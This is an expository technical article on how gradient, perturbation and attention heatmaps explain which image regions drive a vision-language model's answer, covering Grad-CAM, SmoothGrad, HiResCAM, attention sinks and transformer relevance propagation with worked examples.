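# Gradient and Perturbation Heatmaps for Explaining Which Image Regions Drive a Multimodal Model's Answer

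## What does it mean for an image region to drive a model's answer?

A heatmap, or saliency map, gives each pixel or patch of an image a score for its influence on one output of a model. People use heatmaps to check vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and produce either text or a score for how well the two match. There are two main ways to compute a heatmap. Gradient methods work backwards through the network from the answer, and require access to the network's internals. Perturbation methods alter the image, run the model again and record how the answer changes.

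The resulting heatmaps look alike but can mean quite different things. Suppose the image shows a street with a bus, the question is "What number is on the bus?", and the model answers "14". A bright spot over the number supports at least three different statements about the model, and the heatmap alone does not show which one is true. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model takes in an image and produces an answer.

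### From image to answer

The simplest relevant model here is the dual encoder, and the best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a second network does the same for a text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs. Training moves the vectors of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. Given the street photo and the sentence "a number 14 bus", CLIP returns a match score instead of a written answer, and a heatmap for CLIP explains that score. Many newer VLMs use CLIP's image encoder as a component, as *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes.

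Visual question answering networks came earlier. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set the task of answering free-form questions about images and supplied about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. Most of the networks that followed were classifiers with one output for each answer on a fixed list, so they could answer "14" only if it was on the list. *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018) reports that the list usually held the 1,000 most frequent answers for the first version of the dataset and around 3,000 for the second.

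Today's VLMs generate free-form text. They have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model (Luo, Fan and colleagues, *To Sink or Not to Sink*, 2025). The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and computes a vector for each. The connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The resulting image tokens sit in the language model's input just as word vectors do, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for Qwen 2.5 VL.

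An image token often covers more than one patch. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, then averages over neighbours to shrink the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 image tokens. Each token covers 56 × 56 pixels. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 tokens for the same image, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. A heatmap with one score per image token can be no finer than these squares. If the number on the bus is 50 pixels wide, a single Gemma 3 token may hold the whole number and some of the windscreen. Smaller patches would give more detail, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that they also make the sequence longer and require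 more computation.

An image token also holds information about more than its own patch. Inside the vision encoder, every patch vector can draw on every other, so the token for a stretch of road may carry information about the bus.

The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, where a text token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

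p(token k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step, so each prediction depends on the image tokens, the question and the answer so far. If "14" is a single token, its logit can serve as the target score, and the heatmap explains how that score depends on the image.

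### Sensitive, necessary, sufficient

A bright spot might mean, first, that the target score is sensitive to the region. The gradient measures this sensitivity as the rate at which the score would change if one pixel value rose very slightly and everything else stayed the same. With a gradient of 0.5, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. This describes how the score changes for photos almost identical to the actual one, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Bastings and Filippova (2020) stress this distinction in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. In the one-line model S = 3x, the gradient is 3 for every value of x, but x contributes nothing to the score when it is 0.

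A bright spot might also mean that the region is necessary, meaning that hiding it from the full photo changes the answer. Or the region might be sufficient, meaning that the answer stays the same when everything else is hidden. Kelly and Chockler (2025) formally define both properties for image classifiers in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They also require the region to be minimal, so that no smaller part of it would do. Both properties depend on the fill value, which is what replaces the hidden pixels, such as flat grey, a blur or another image.

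Now suppose that the photo shows the bus at an angle, with "14" on the front and "14" again on the side. An invented formula shows how far apart the three readings can come. Let f and s stand for how legible the front and side numbers are, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (clear), and let g stand in the same way for a patch of glare on the windscreen. Say that the logit of "14" is

S = 10 · min(1, f + s) − 0.5 · g

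and that the model answers "14" as long as S stays above 6, the logit of the next-best answer. In the photo f, s and g all equal 1, so S is 9.5.

| Region | Gradient | Answer with the region hidden | Answer from the region alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front number | 0 | "14" (S = 9.5) | "14" (S = 10) |
| Side number | 0 | "14" (S = 9.5) | "14" (S = 10) |
| Both numbers together | 0 for each | something else (S = −0.5) | "14" (S = 10) |
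| Glare | −0.5 | "14" (S = 10) | something else (S = −0.5) |

A heatmap of gradient sizes would highlight the glare but neither number. Hiding regions one at a time would show no region to be necessary, because the model could still get the answer from one number when the other was hidden. Showing regions one at a time would highlight both numbers, because either is enough on its own. All three heatmaps are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who used the gradient heatmap to judge which regions are enough to produce the answer would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the numbers.

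A region can also be necessary without being sufficient. If the only number on the bus is "14", the digit "1" is necessary because the model answers "4" without it, but it is not sufficient because the model answers "1" when only that digit is visible.

Redundant evidence of the two-number kind is fairly common, at least for image classifiers. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photos into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for the smallest sets that, shown alone, kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. For about 80% of the photos, ten patches or fewer were enough. Their widest search found two or more sufficient regions with no patch in common for about 18% of photos, and for about 31% when the regions could share one patch. The true shares may be higher because such a search can miss regions. These percentages need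 not carry over to a VLM reading a bus number, which is a different task from classifying a photo. Still, when a heatmap shows only one region, a second might have been sufficient too.

Even when a region is sufficient for an answer, revealing more of the photo can change that answer. Kelly and Chockler give an example with a photo of a ladybug. A small set of pixels was enough for the classifier to output "ladybug", but adding no more than 20 further pixels from the same photo changed the output to a young newt. The whole photo gave "ladybug" again. Whether a region counts as sufficient also depends on the confidence threshold. In another of their examples, a small region preserved the label "washbasin", but the classifier's confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04. That region is sufficient by their basic definition but falls far short of the 90% rule of Shitole and colleagues.

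### Faithful and plausible

A heatmap is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects to see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

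In the street photo, the model might have taken "14" from a route sign at the bus stop, or even guessed it from the text prompt alone. If it used the sign, a heatmap that highlights the bus would look right but be unfaithful, and a faithful heatmap that highlights the sign would look broken. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Scoring a heatmap against boxes that people drew around the "correct" object also relies on human judgement, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

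They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. As the two-number bus example shows, a heatmap can be perfectly faithful about sensitivity but badly misleading about necessity, so anyone testing a heatmap's faithfulness also has to specify which of the two they are testing.

### Why attention weights are not influence

The commonest picture of where a model "looks" involves neither gradients nor altered images. It shows attention weights. In each layer of a transformer, the type of network inside nearly all current VLMs, a token updates its own vector by mixing in information from other tokens. For token i the mixture is

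oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. To draw an attention map, one takes the weights that the answer token places on the image tokens and lays them over the photo. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, do this for models that answer questions about charts, combining the weights from every layer, and report support from a deletion test.

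αᵢⱼ measures only how much the model attended to position j at one step. The effect on the answer also depends on vⱼ, which may be close to zero, and on the later layers, which may amplify the result or cancel it. vⱼ may also contain information from elsewhere in the photo. Bastings and Filippova make this their main argument against attention as an explanation, since gradient and occlusion methods cover the whole path from input to output and attention covers only one point along it. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a perturbation method for VLMs, accordingly classes attention scores as "routing" and separates them from occlusion scores, which measure necessity, and from the scores of regions shown alone, which measure sufficiency.

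The first experiments on this question used text classifiers. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and that quite different weights could often produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights directly and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Other researchers replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and attention contributed little to the predictions of those small classifiers anyway. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, tested VLMs themselves, so their result is harder to dismiss. They replaced learned attention weights with preset values such as random noise, and on most datasets the models did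 about as well as before or better. Where noise can replace the weights without hurting performance, a heatmap of the weights cannot be a reliable guide to what the answer depended on.

Attention maps also tend to have bright spots in odd places, such as a patch of empty sky. A token's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no other token holds useful information for it, so models learn to put the spare weight on a few fixed positions. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named these positions attention sinks. In VLMs, some image tokens, mostly in the background, become sinks and receive heavy attention whatever the question is.

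Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, blocked the text tokens from reading these image sinks and saw little change in performance, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially. Some sinks do carry information, however. Luo and colleagues measured about 1.1% to 1.3% of attention on each sink token, against 0.15% on an ordinary image token, and found that the sinks which originate in the vision encoder carry a coarse summary of the whole scene. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds in vision transformers. In one kind, the vector vⱼ is less than a fifth of the usual length, so the sink contributes almost nothing despite its high attention weight. In the other, the vector has ordinary length and many tokens receive the same update from it. The two look identical on an attention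 map. If the map highlights a patch of sky above the bus, that patch may have contributed almost nothing to the answer "14", or it may have passed on information about the whole street, but in neither case did the answer depend on what the sky looked like.

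## How does a gradient become a heatmap?

Unlike an attention weight, a gradient reflects the whole path from the pixels to the answer. It also takes little computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients for training a neural network, starts from one number at the output and works backwards layer by layer, multiplying rates of change. Training needs the gradient for each of the network's weights. For a heatmap, the weights stay fixed and the procedure continues to the pixels, where it gives one number for each colour channel of each pixel, or about 150,000 numbers for a 224 × 224 photo. Researchers developed the methods below mainly on convolutional image classifiers, the standard vision networks before transformers.

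### Gradients at the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to read directly. If the score of a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, S = w · x + b, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given photo x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

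The gradient w takes the place of the weights. To get one score per pixel, they dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three colour values:

M(i, j) = max over colours c of |w(i, j, c)|

M is therefore a heatmap of sensitivity. The target score was the logit of the class. The class's probability would also have depended on the other classes, since it rises when their logits fall.

They entered the method in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photos. It failed on 46.4% of the test photos, against 29.9% for the winner, but it was trained only on image labels, not boxes. The result also depended on a colour-based segmentation step. The heatmap might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it to start the segmentation, which filled in the rest.

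A plain gradient heatmap consists of scattered dots that only roughly follow the object. One way to clean it up is to change the backward pass. Most convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. The deconvnet, an earlier visualisation method by Zeiler and Fergus, ignores that input and blocks the backward signal wherever the signal itself is negative.

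Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that the deconvnet gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network. The deconvnet relies on max-pooling layers, which their network lacked. Their alternative, guided backpropagation, blocks the signal at a ReLU if either the unit's input in the forward pass or the signal coming back is negative.

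| Input to the ReLU | Signal arriving from above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the unit is active and pushes the score down, so guided backpropagation sets its gradient to zero. The pictures are much sharper, but their values are no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves note. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation can identify negative influence on the output.

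The sharpness is also misleading. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. Guided backpropagation also fails a randomization test, because its pictures stay convincing when the network's weights are random.

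Another way to improve on the plain gradient is to multiply it by the pixel value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The product comes closer to measuring an input's contribution than the gradient alone, which measures sensitivity. In the earlier model S = 3x, the product is 0 when x is 0, which is the correct contribution. When the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias b, the products add up to exactly S − b.

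Multiplying the gradient by the image works only if a pixel value of zero means "nothing there". *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has a pixel value of 0, the ball can never appear in the heatmap, even when the network recognises it correctly. Many networks first subtract an average colour from the image, so pixels of that colour are missing from the heatmap instead. The multiplication can also copy the image's edges into a heatmap that had none.

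The product also doesn't help where the gradient is zero. In the two-number bus example, both numbers would still score 0. This is a case of saturation, which a later method, integrated gradients, tries to solve.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues had their own explanation for the dots. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply over distances too small to matter. To check, they moved a photo in small steps towards a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every photo along the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel changed a great deal. If one gradient is that unstable, an average over many nearby photos should be more informative. SmoothGrad computes

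M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

where each εₖ is fresh random noise with standard deviation σ. On the classifier Inception v3, a σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking heatmaps, and going beyond 50 copies changed little. The price is 50 backward passes instead of one.

They judged the results by eye on a random sample of 200 photos, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object, which measures plausibility. They concede that the scattered dots might faithfully show how the network decides, in which case smoothing would remove information. *AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that the added noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, and that these invalid images add noise of their own to the average, as much as 12.62% by its measure.

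How gradient values are converted to colours affects what a reader sees. A dark ball on a bright background can give a negative gradient where a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one, so Smilkov and colleagues got clearer heatmaps for ImageNet photos by ignoring the sign. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset. A few pixels also have far larger gradients than the rest, and the heatmap may be almost entirely black unless the software caps those values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

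### Grad-CAM step by step

SmoothGrad smooths a heatmap that still has one score per pixel. A year earlier, in *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) had computed the heatmap at a late layer of the network instead. They objected that existing pixel heatmaps hardly depended on the answer. For a photo of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same heatmap for "cat" as for "dog".

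A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, or channels. Each map records how strongly a learned pattern, perhaps a wheel or a digit, appears at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it holds the most abstract patterns that still have a position.

Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the target score S over the Z positions of each feature map Aₖ, which gives one weight per channel:

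αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps the positive part:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The averaging comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works only for networks that average each feature map into a single number and take a weighted sum of the results:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

In such a network the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, so averaging it loses no information. Swapping the order of the two sums also divides the score exactly among the positions. Grad-CAM applies the same method to networks where the gradient varies by position, and there the division is no longer exact.

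Take a 2 × 2 grid with two channels. Suppose the target score is the logit of "14". The first channel responds to the number on the bus at the top left, and the second to a sign for another route at the bottom right:

A₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 0]], with weight α₁ = 0.5

A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 3]], with weight α₂ = −0.2

| Position | 0.5 × A₁ | −0.2 × A₂ | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
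| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The heatmap has one bright cell, over the bus number. If this were a CAM network, the score would be 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the route sign cancels more than half of the evidence for "14", but on the heatmap it looks the same as the two empty cells.

### What the positive part leaves out

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other objects. Without it, their error at locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that the ReLU keeps the heatmap on the object, but the negative regions can still affect the score. Reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation shows these regions, which they call a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and only the bottom right has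 a positive value, 0.6.

Software usually rescales the finished heatmap so that its brightest point equals 1, which also hides how strong the evidence was. In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photo of a cat and a dog, imperceptibly to a person, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The heatmaps for the cat and the dog still highlighted the right animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a clean heatmap can appear for an answer to which the model gives almost no probability.

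Several later methods apply a ReLU earlier, to the gradients. This changes the result wherever some channels contribute positively and others negatively. If one channel contributes 1.0 at a position and another −0.6, a ReLU after the sum leaves the net effect of 0.4, but a ReLU on the gradients leaves 1.0. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) argues for Grad-CAM's order because a region should be highlighted only if its total contribution is positive. *DEX-AR* (2026), a heatmap method for VLMs, nevertheless keeps only the positive gradients. On LLaVA, this raised the overlap between heatmap and object from 24.54 to 33.05 on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain was 2 points or less on Florence-2 and PaliGemma.

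### What the averaging blurs

Averaging the gradients can put the highlight in the wrong place. This happens if the two feature maps from the example stay the same but the gradient varies from cell to cell. In the first channel, the gradient is now 0.2 at the top left and 0.6 elsewhere. In the second, it is 0.4 at the bottom right and −0.4 elsewhere. The averages are still 0.5 and −0.2, so Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as before. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 at the top left and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 at the bottom right. If the rest of the network is a single weighted sum, the bottom-right cell, which Grad-CAM left blank, contributed three times as much as the highlighted top-left cell.

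Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed using the cell-by-cell product, HiResCAM, to fix it. This is gradient times input again, with the feature maps as the input. For networks with one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer, they prove that the products are the terms that add up to the score, apart from a constant. The proof doesn't hold for networks with more layers after the last convolutional layer. It also covers only cells of the feature map, and each cell depends on a much wider area of the photo than the square it sits over.

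On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made a network appear to base its lung findings on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. On everyday photos, though, Grad-CAM looked better despite being less accurate. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of heatmaps and, for most kinds of object, more often called Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and better focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped more with the objects' outlines (31.8 vs. 29.1 on one network and 29.4 vs. 28.9 on another). Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. That rule would also exclude the LLaVA figures as evidence of faithfulness.

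Transformers have token vectors instead of convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM has to be adapted to work on them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 175 papers it examined do not fully explain how they did this.

### Why the blobs are round

A Grad-CAM heatmap has the same resolution as the feature maps used to compute it. For VGG-16, the classifier in many of the original experiments, the heatmap has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of a 224-pixel photo. Software enlarges the heatmap to the photo's size using bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages. The enlarged heatmap shows 0.5 halfway between a cell with value 1 and a neighbour with value 0. The soft, round blobs in published Grad-CAM figures come largely from this step, so their exact outlines are not evidence about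 the model.

Grad-CAM heatmaps can miss thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to train a segmentation network, the network missed some bicycles, and they suspected the heatmap's coarse grid was the cause. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the earlier the layer, the less accurately its heatmap located the object, because earlier layers respond more to local detail than to whole objects.

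Their other remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the guided backpropagation picture. Crowd workers identified which of two objects a picture was meant to explain in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. The fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation. If the result shows a cat's stripes, Grad-CAM is why the cat is highlighted and the dog is not, but the stripes may simply be copied from the photo.

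### First uses on questions and captions

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, applied these methods to visual question answering shortly before Grad-CAM appeared. Their model had a convolutional network for the image, a recurrent network for the question and a classifier that chose the answer. They computed guided backpropagation from the probability of the predicted answer and compared it with occlusion, in which they divided the image into a 16 × 16 grid, covered one cell at a time with grey and recorded how far the probability fell.

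They applied the same method to the question, dropping one word at a time. Question words such as "what" were most often the most important, followed by adjectives and nouns. In one question, which the model answered with "broccoli", the most important word was "vegetable". They could also use the number of occlusions that changed the answer to predict, with 72% accuracy, whether the model had answered correctly.

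For 1,374 image-question pairs, people sharpened the parts of a blurred photo that they needed to answer the question. Image heatmaps from guided backpropagation had a rank correlation of 0.292 with these human maps, and those from occlusion had 0.173. Two people's maps correlated at 0.623. Selvaraju and colleagues later ran Grad-CAM on the same model with 1,374 pairs from the same collection and got 0.136.

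This ranks the methods by how well they match where people look, so it again measures plausibility, and the top method tends to redraw the photo regardless of what the network decided. The order changes when the methods are compared with the model's own behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps for an image classifier with the effect of covering patches on 2,510 photos. Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168, though neither figure is high.

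For captions, Selvaraju and colleagues used neuraltalk2, a captioning model with no attention mechanism, and took the log-probability of the whole caption as the target score. One heatmap highlighted the pizza and the man mentioned in the caption, but not a nearby woman the caption didn't mention. They also used neuraltalk2 to compute heatmaps for captions that another model had written for particular regions of a photo. The highlights fell on the matching regions, although neuraltalk2 had never been trained on regions.

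In visual question answering, the target score was the score of a chosen answer, which could differ from the model's own answer. When asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, the model answered "red", and the heatmap for that answer covered the red lower part. The heatmap for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. A method that depends on the answer should behave this way, but the example is a single, hand-picked photo.

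Selvaraju and colleagues also used heatmaps to diagnose models, though the evidence for their diagnoses was uneven. A classifier meant to distinguish doctors from nurses seemed to rely on faces and hairstyles, and in its training photos 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added photos of female doctors and male nurses and retrained it, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. They also examined a question answering model that gave "tennis ball" as the object a person was hitting, and concluded from the heatmap that the answer was a guess based on context rather than on the ball itself. They may be right, but a 14 × 14 heatmap could miss something as small as a tennis ball. Covering the ball and repeating the question would have tested this more directly.

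## How are gradient methods adapted to transformers that read images and text?

Grad-CAM works on the grids that convolutional layers produce, but transformers don't produce such grids. Each transformer layer, or block, takes in a list of token vectors and outputs a list of the same length. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224 × 224 photo into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final prediction. Every block therefore handles 197 vectors of 768 numbers each.

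The usual way to get grids back is to drop the class token and arrange the other 196 vectors in the order of their patches, normally row by row from the top left. The first number of every vector then forms one 14 × 14 grid, the second forms another, and so on, and Grad-CAM can treat these grids as 768 channels. The result is harder to interpret because, after many rounds of attention, a vector may hold little information about its own patch.

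### Choosing a feature map

A block has two steps. First, attention mixes information between tokens. It does this in several heads that run side by side, each with its own attention weights. Then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. After each step, the block adds the result to the vectors that came in. Wall and colleagues describe six places in a block where a researcher could take the "feature map":

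| Place in the block | What it holds |
|---|---|
| After the first normalisation | One vector per token, before this block mixes them |
| Attention weights of a head | How much each token draws on every other token |
| Output of a head | One vector per token, after mixing |
| After the second normalisation | The mixed vectors, rescaled for the feed-forward network |
| Output of the feed-forward network | What that network adds to each token |
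| Output of the block | The sum that goes on to the next block |

Grad-CAM computes its channel weights by averaging the gradient over all positions, which in a transformer means all patch tokens, but some adaptations use only the gradient at the class token. At the output of the last block, the classifier uses only the class token, so every patch token has a gradient of zero and averaging over them gives a blank heatmap.

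When gradient methods are applied to attention weights, the attention heads take the place of channels. A common version takes the class token's row from each head's attention matrix, where each row has one weight per patch, and adds the rows together using gradient-based weights. The software can apply the ReLU before or after this sum, and the order changes the result when some heads contribute negative values.

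ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so six places in each block and two kinds of weighting already give 144 different heatmaps for one photo and one answer. Wall and colleagues drew them for a photo of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of the dog. The middle blocks often gave more convincing heatmaps than the last block. This variety gives a researcher a lot of room to pick the best-looking heatmap, and one photo can't show which choice is best.

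Some VLMs contain cross-attention blocks, in which text tokens draw on image tokens, and this narrows the choice of what to build a heatmap from. If the text has 10 tokens and the image has 196, each head's attention matrix has 10 rows and 196 columns, and every row can be laid over the image. The block's output has only 10 vectors, one per text token, so neither it nor anything computed from it later in the block has an image layout to recover. That leaves the attention matrix and the image tokens entering the block, and only the matrix records how text and image interact.

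The matrix also allows a separate heatmap for each word. For text token j and patch i,

L(j, i) = ReLU( Σₕ wₕⱼ Aₕ(j, i) )

where Aₕ is the attention matrix of head h and wₕⱼ is the gradient of the target score averaged over row j. Wall and colleagues tried this on BLIP, a VLM that can score how well an image and a text match. The highlighted regions changed with both the word and the layer. In later layers the heatmaps for ordinary words could fade to nothing, since BLIP reads its match score from the text's class token and the gradient at other words approaches zero.

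To find out how researchers handle these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers mentioning both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 from the CVF and NeurIPS conference archives and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of these, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer, and the team read them all. In 101 papers (58%), the only references for the method were to versions designed for convolutional networks. Another 17 cited just a code library, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified an adaptation or named an earlier one that they followed, and these used 13 different methods.

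The audit covers three outlets, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. In most of the papers (135), the heatmap was only an illustration, so an unreported choice misleads only the reader. The other 23 papers used the heatmap within a system, for example to decide which patches to mask, where the choice also affects the system's output.

### Following relevance through the layers

The Grad-CAM variants above use one layer at a time. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) proposed a way to combine all the attention layers. Later papers use several names for this method, including T-MM, TMME, GAME and CheferCAM.

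T-MM first computes the gradient of the target score S with respect to every attention weight. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (A ⊙ ∂S/∂A)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This step fixes one of the main faults of raw attention. A token's new vector is a sum of αᵢⱼvⱼ, so by the chain rule the gradient for αᵢⱼ is

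∂S/∂αᵢⱼ = (∂S/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

An attention sink whose vⱼ is close to zero therefore gets a low score.

The second part of T-MM is a running matrix R, whose entry R(i, j) estimates how much token i has taken from input token j. Before the first layer each token contains only itself, so R starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For each self-attention layer, the update is

R ← R + Ā R

Here is a small invented example. The sequence has three tokens: a patch with the bus number, a patch of road, and the position from which the model predicts the answer. In layer 1, the road token draws on the number token through two heads. The first has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.8, giving 0.4. The second has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of −0.5, giving −0.3, which becomes 0. The average is 0.2. If all other products in this layer are 0, the road token's row in R becomes

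number 0.2, road 1, answer 0

In layer 2, suppose the answer position has an averaged score of 0.1 for the number token and 0.5 for the road token. The update adds 0.1 times the number token's row of R and 0.5 times the road token's row:

number: 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2

road: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These two values are the heatmap. Half of the number's score reached the answer through the road token, and a map of the last layer's attention would have missed that half. Taking only the positive part leaves out the negative head. With that head included, the layer 1 average would have been 0.05 and the number's final score 0.125.

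Models with cross-attention need more bookkeeping. T-MM then keeps separate matrices for text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. The two mixed matrices start at zero because neither side has seen the other yet. When text tokens (t) draw on image tokens (i), the updates are

R_ti ← R_ti + (R̄_tt)ᵀ Ā R̄_ii

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_it

The second update is needed because image tokens may already carry information from the text. Later self-attention among the text tokens spreads image information between them, which the method tracks with R_ti ← R_ti + Ā R_ti. The heatmap is the row of R_ti for the text's class token.

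The bars over R_tt and R_ii mark a normalisation. Multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated scores small, so Chefer and colleagues rescale what each token has taken from others until it adds up to 1, the same weight as the token's own content. This can change the result considerably. In the bus example, the road token's 0.2 for the number would become 1. Suppose a text token then drew on the two patches by cross-attention, with the same scores of 0.1 for the number and 0.5 for the road, and the number token had taken nothing from others. The number would get 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the road 0.5, so the number would now be brighter than the road purely because of the rule for combining layers.

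T-MM replaced an earlier method by the same three researchers, which was based on layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes relevance backwards from the output while keeping the total constant, and it needs a custom version of every type of layer. T-MM needs only the attention weights and their gradients. On an image-only vision transformer, the two methods did about equally well in removal tests.

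### When the target is a match score

CLIP has no cross-attention between image and text. Its match score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector F_I and the text vector F_T:

S = (F_I · F_T) / (|F_I| |F_T|)

The text can influence an image heatmap only through the gradient of S. In the transformer version of CLIP, the image vector comes from the class token alone, so the patch tokens at the end of the last layer have no gradient. Researchers who apply Grad-CAM to CLIP's patch tokens therefore go back to the layer before. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, instead look inside the last attention layer, at the step where the class token collects information from the patches:

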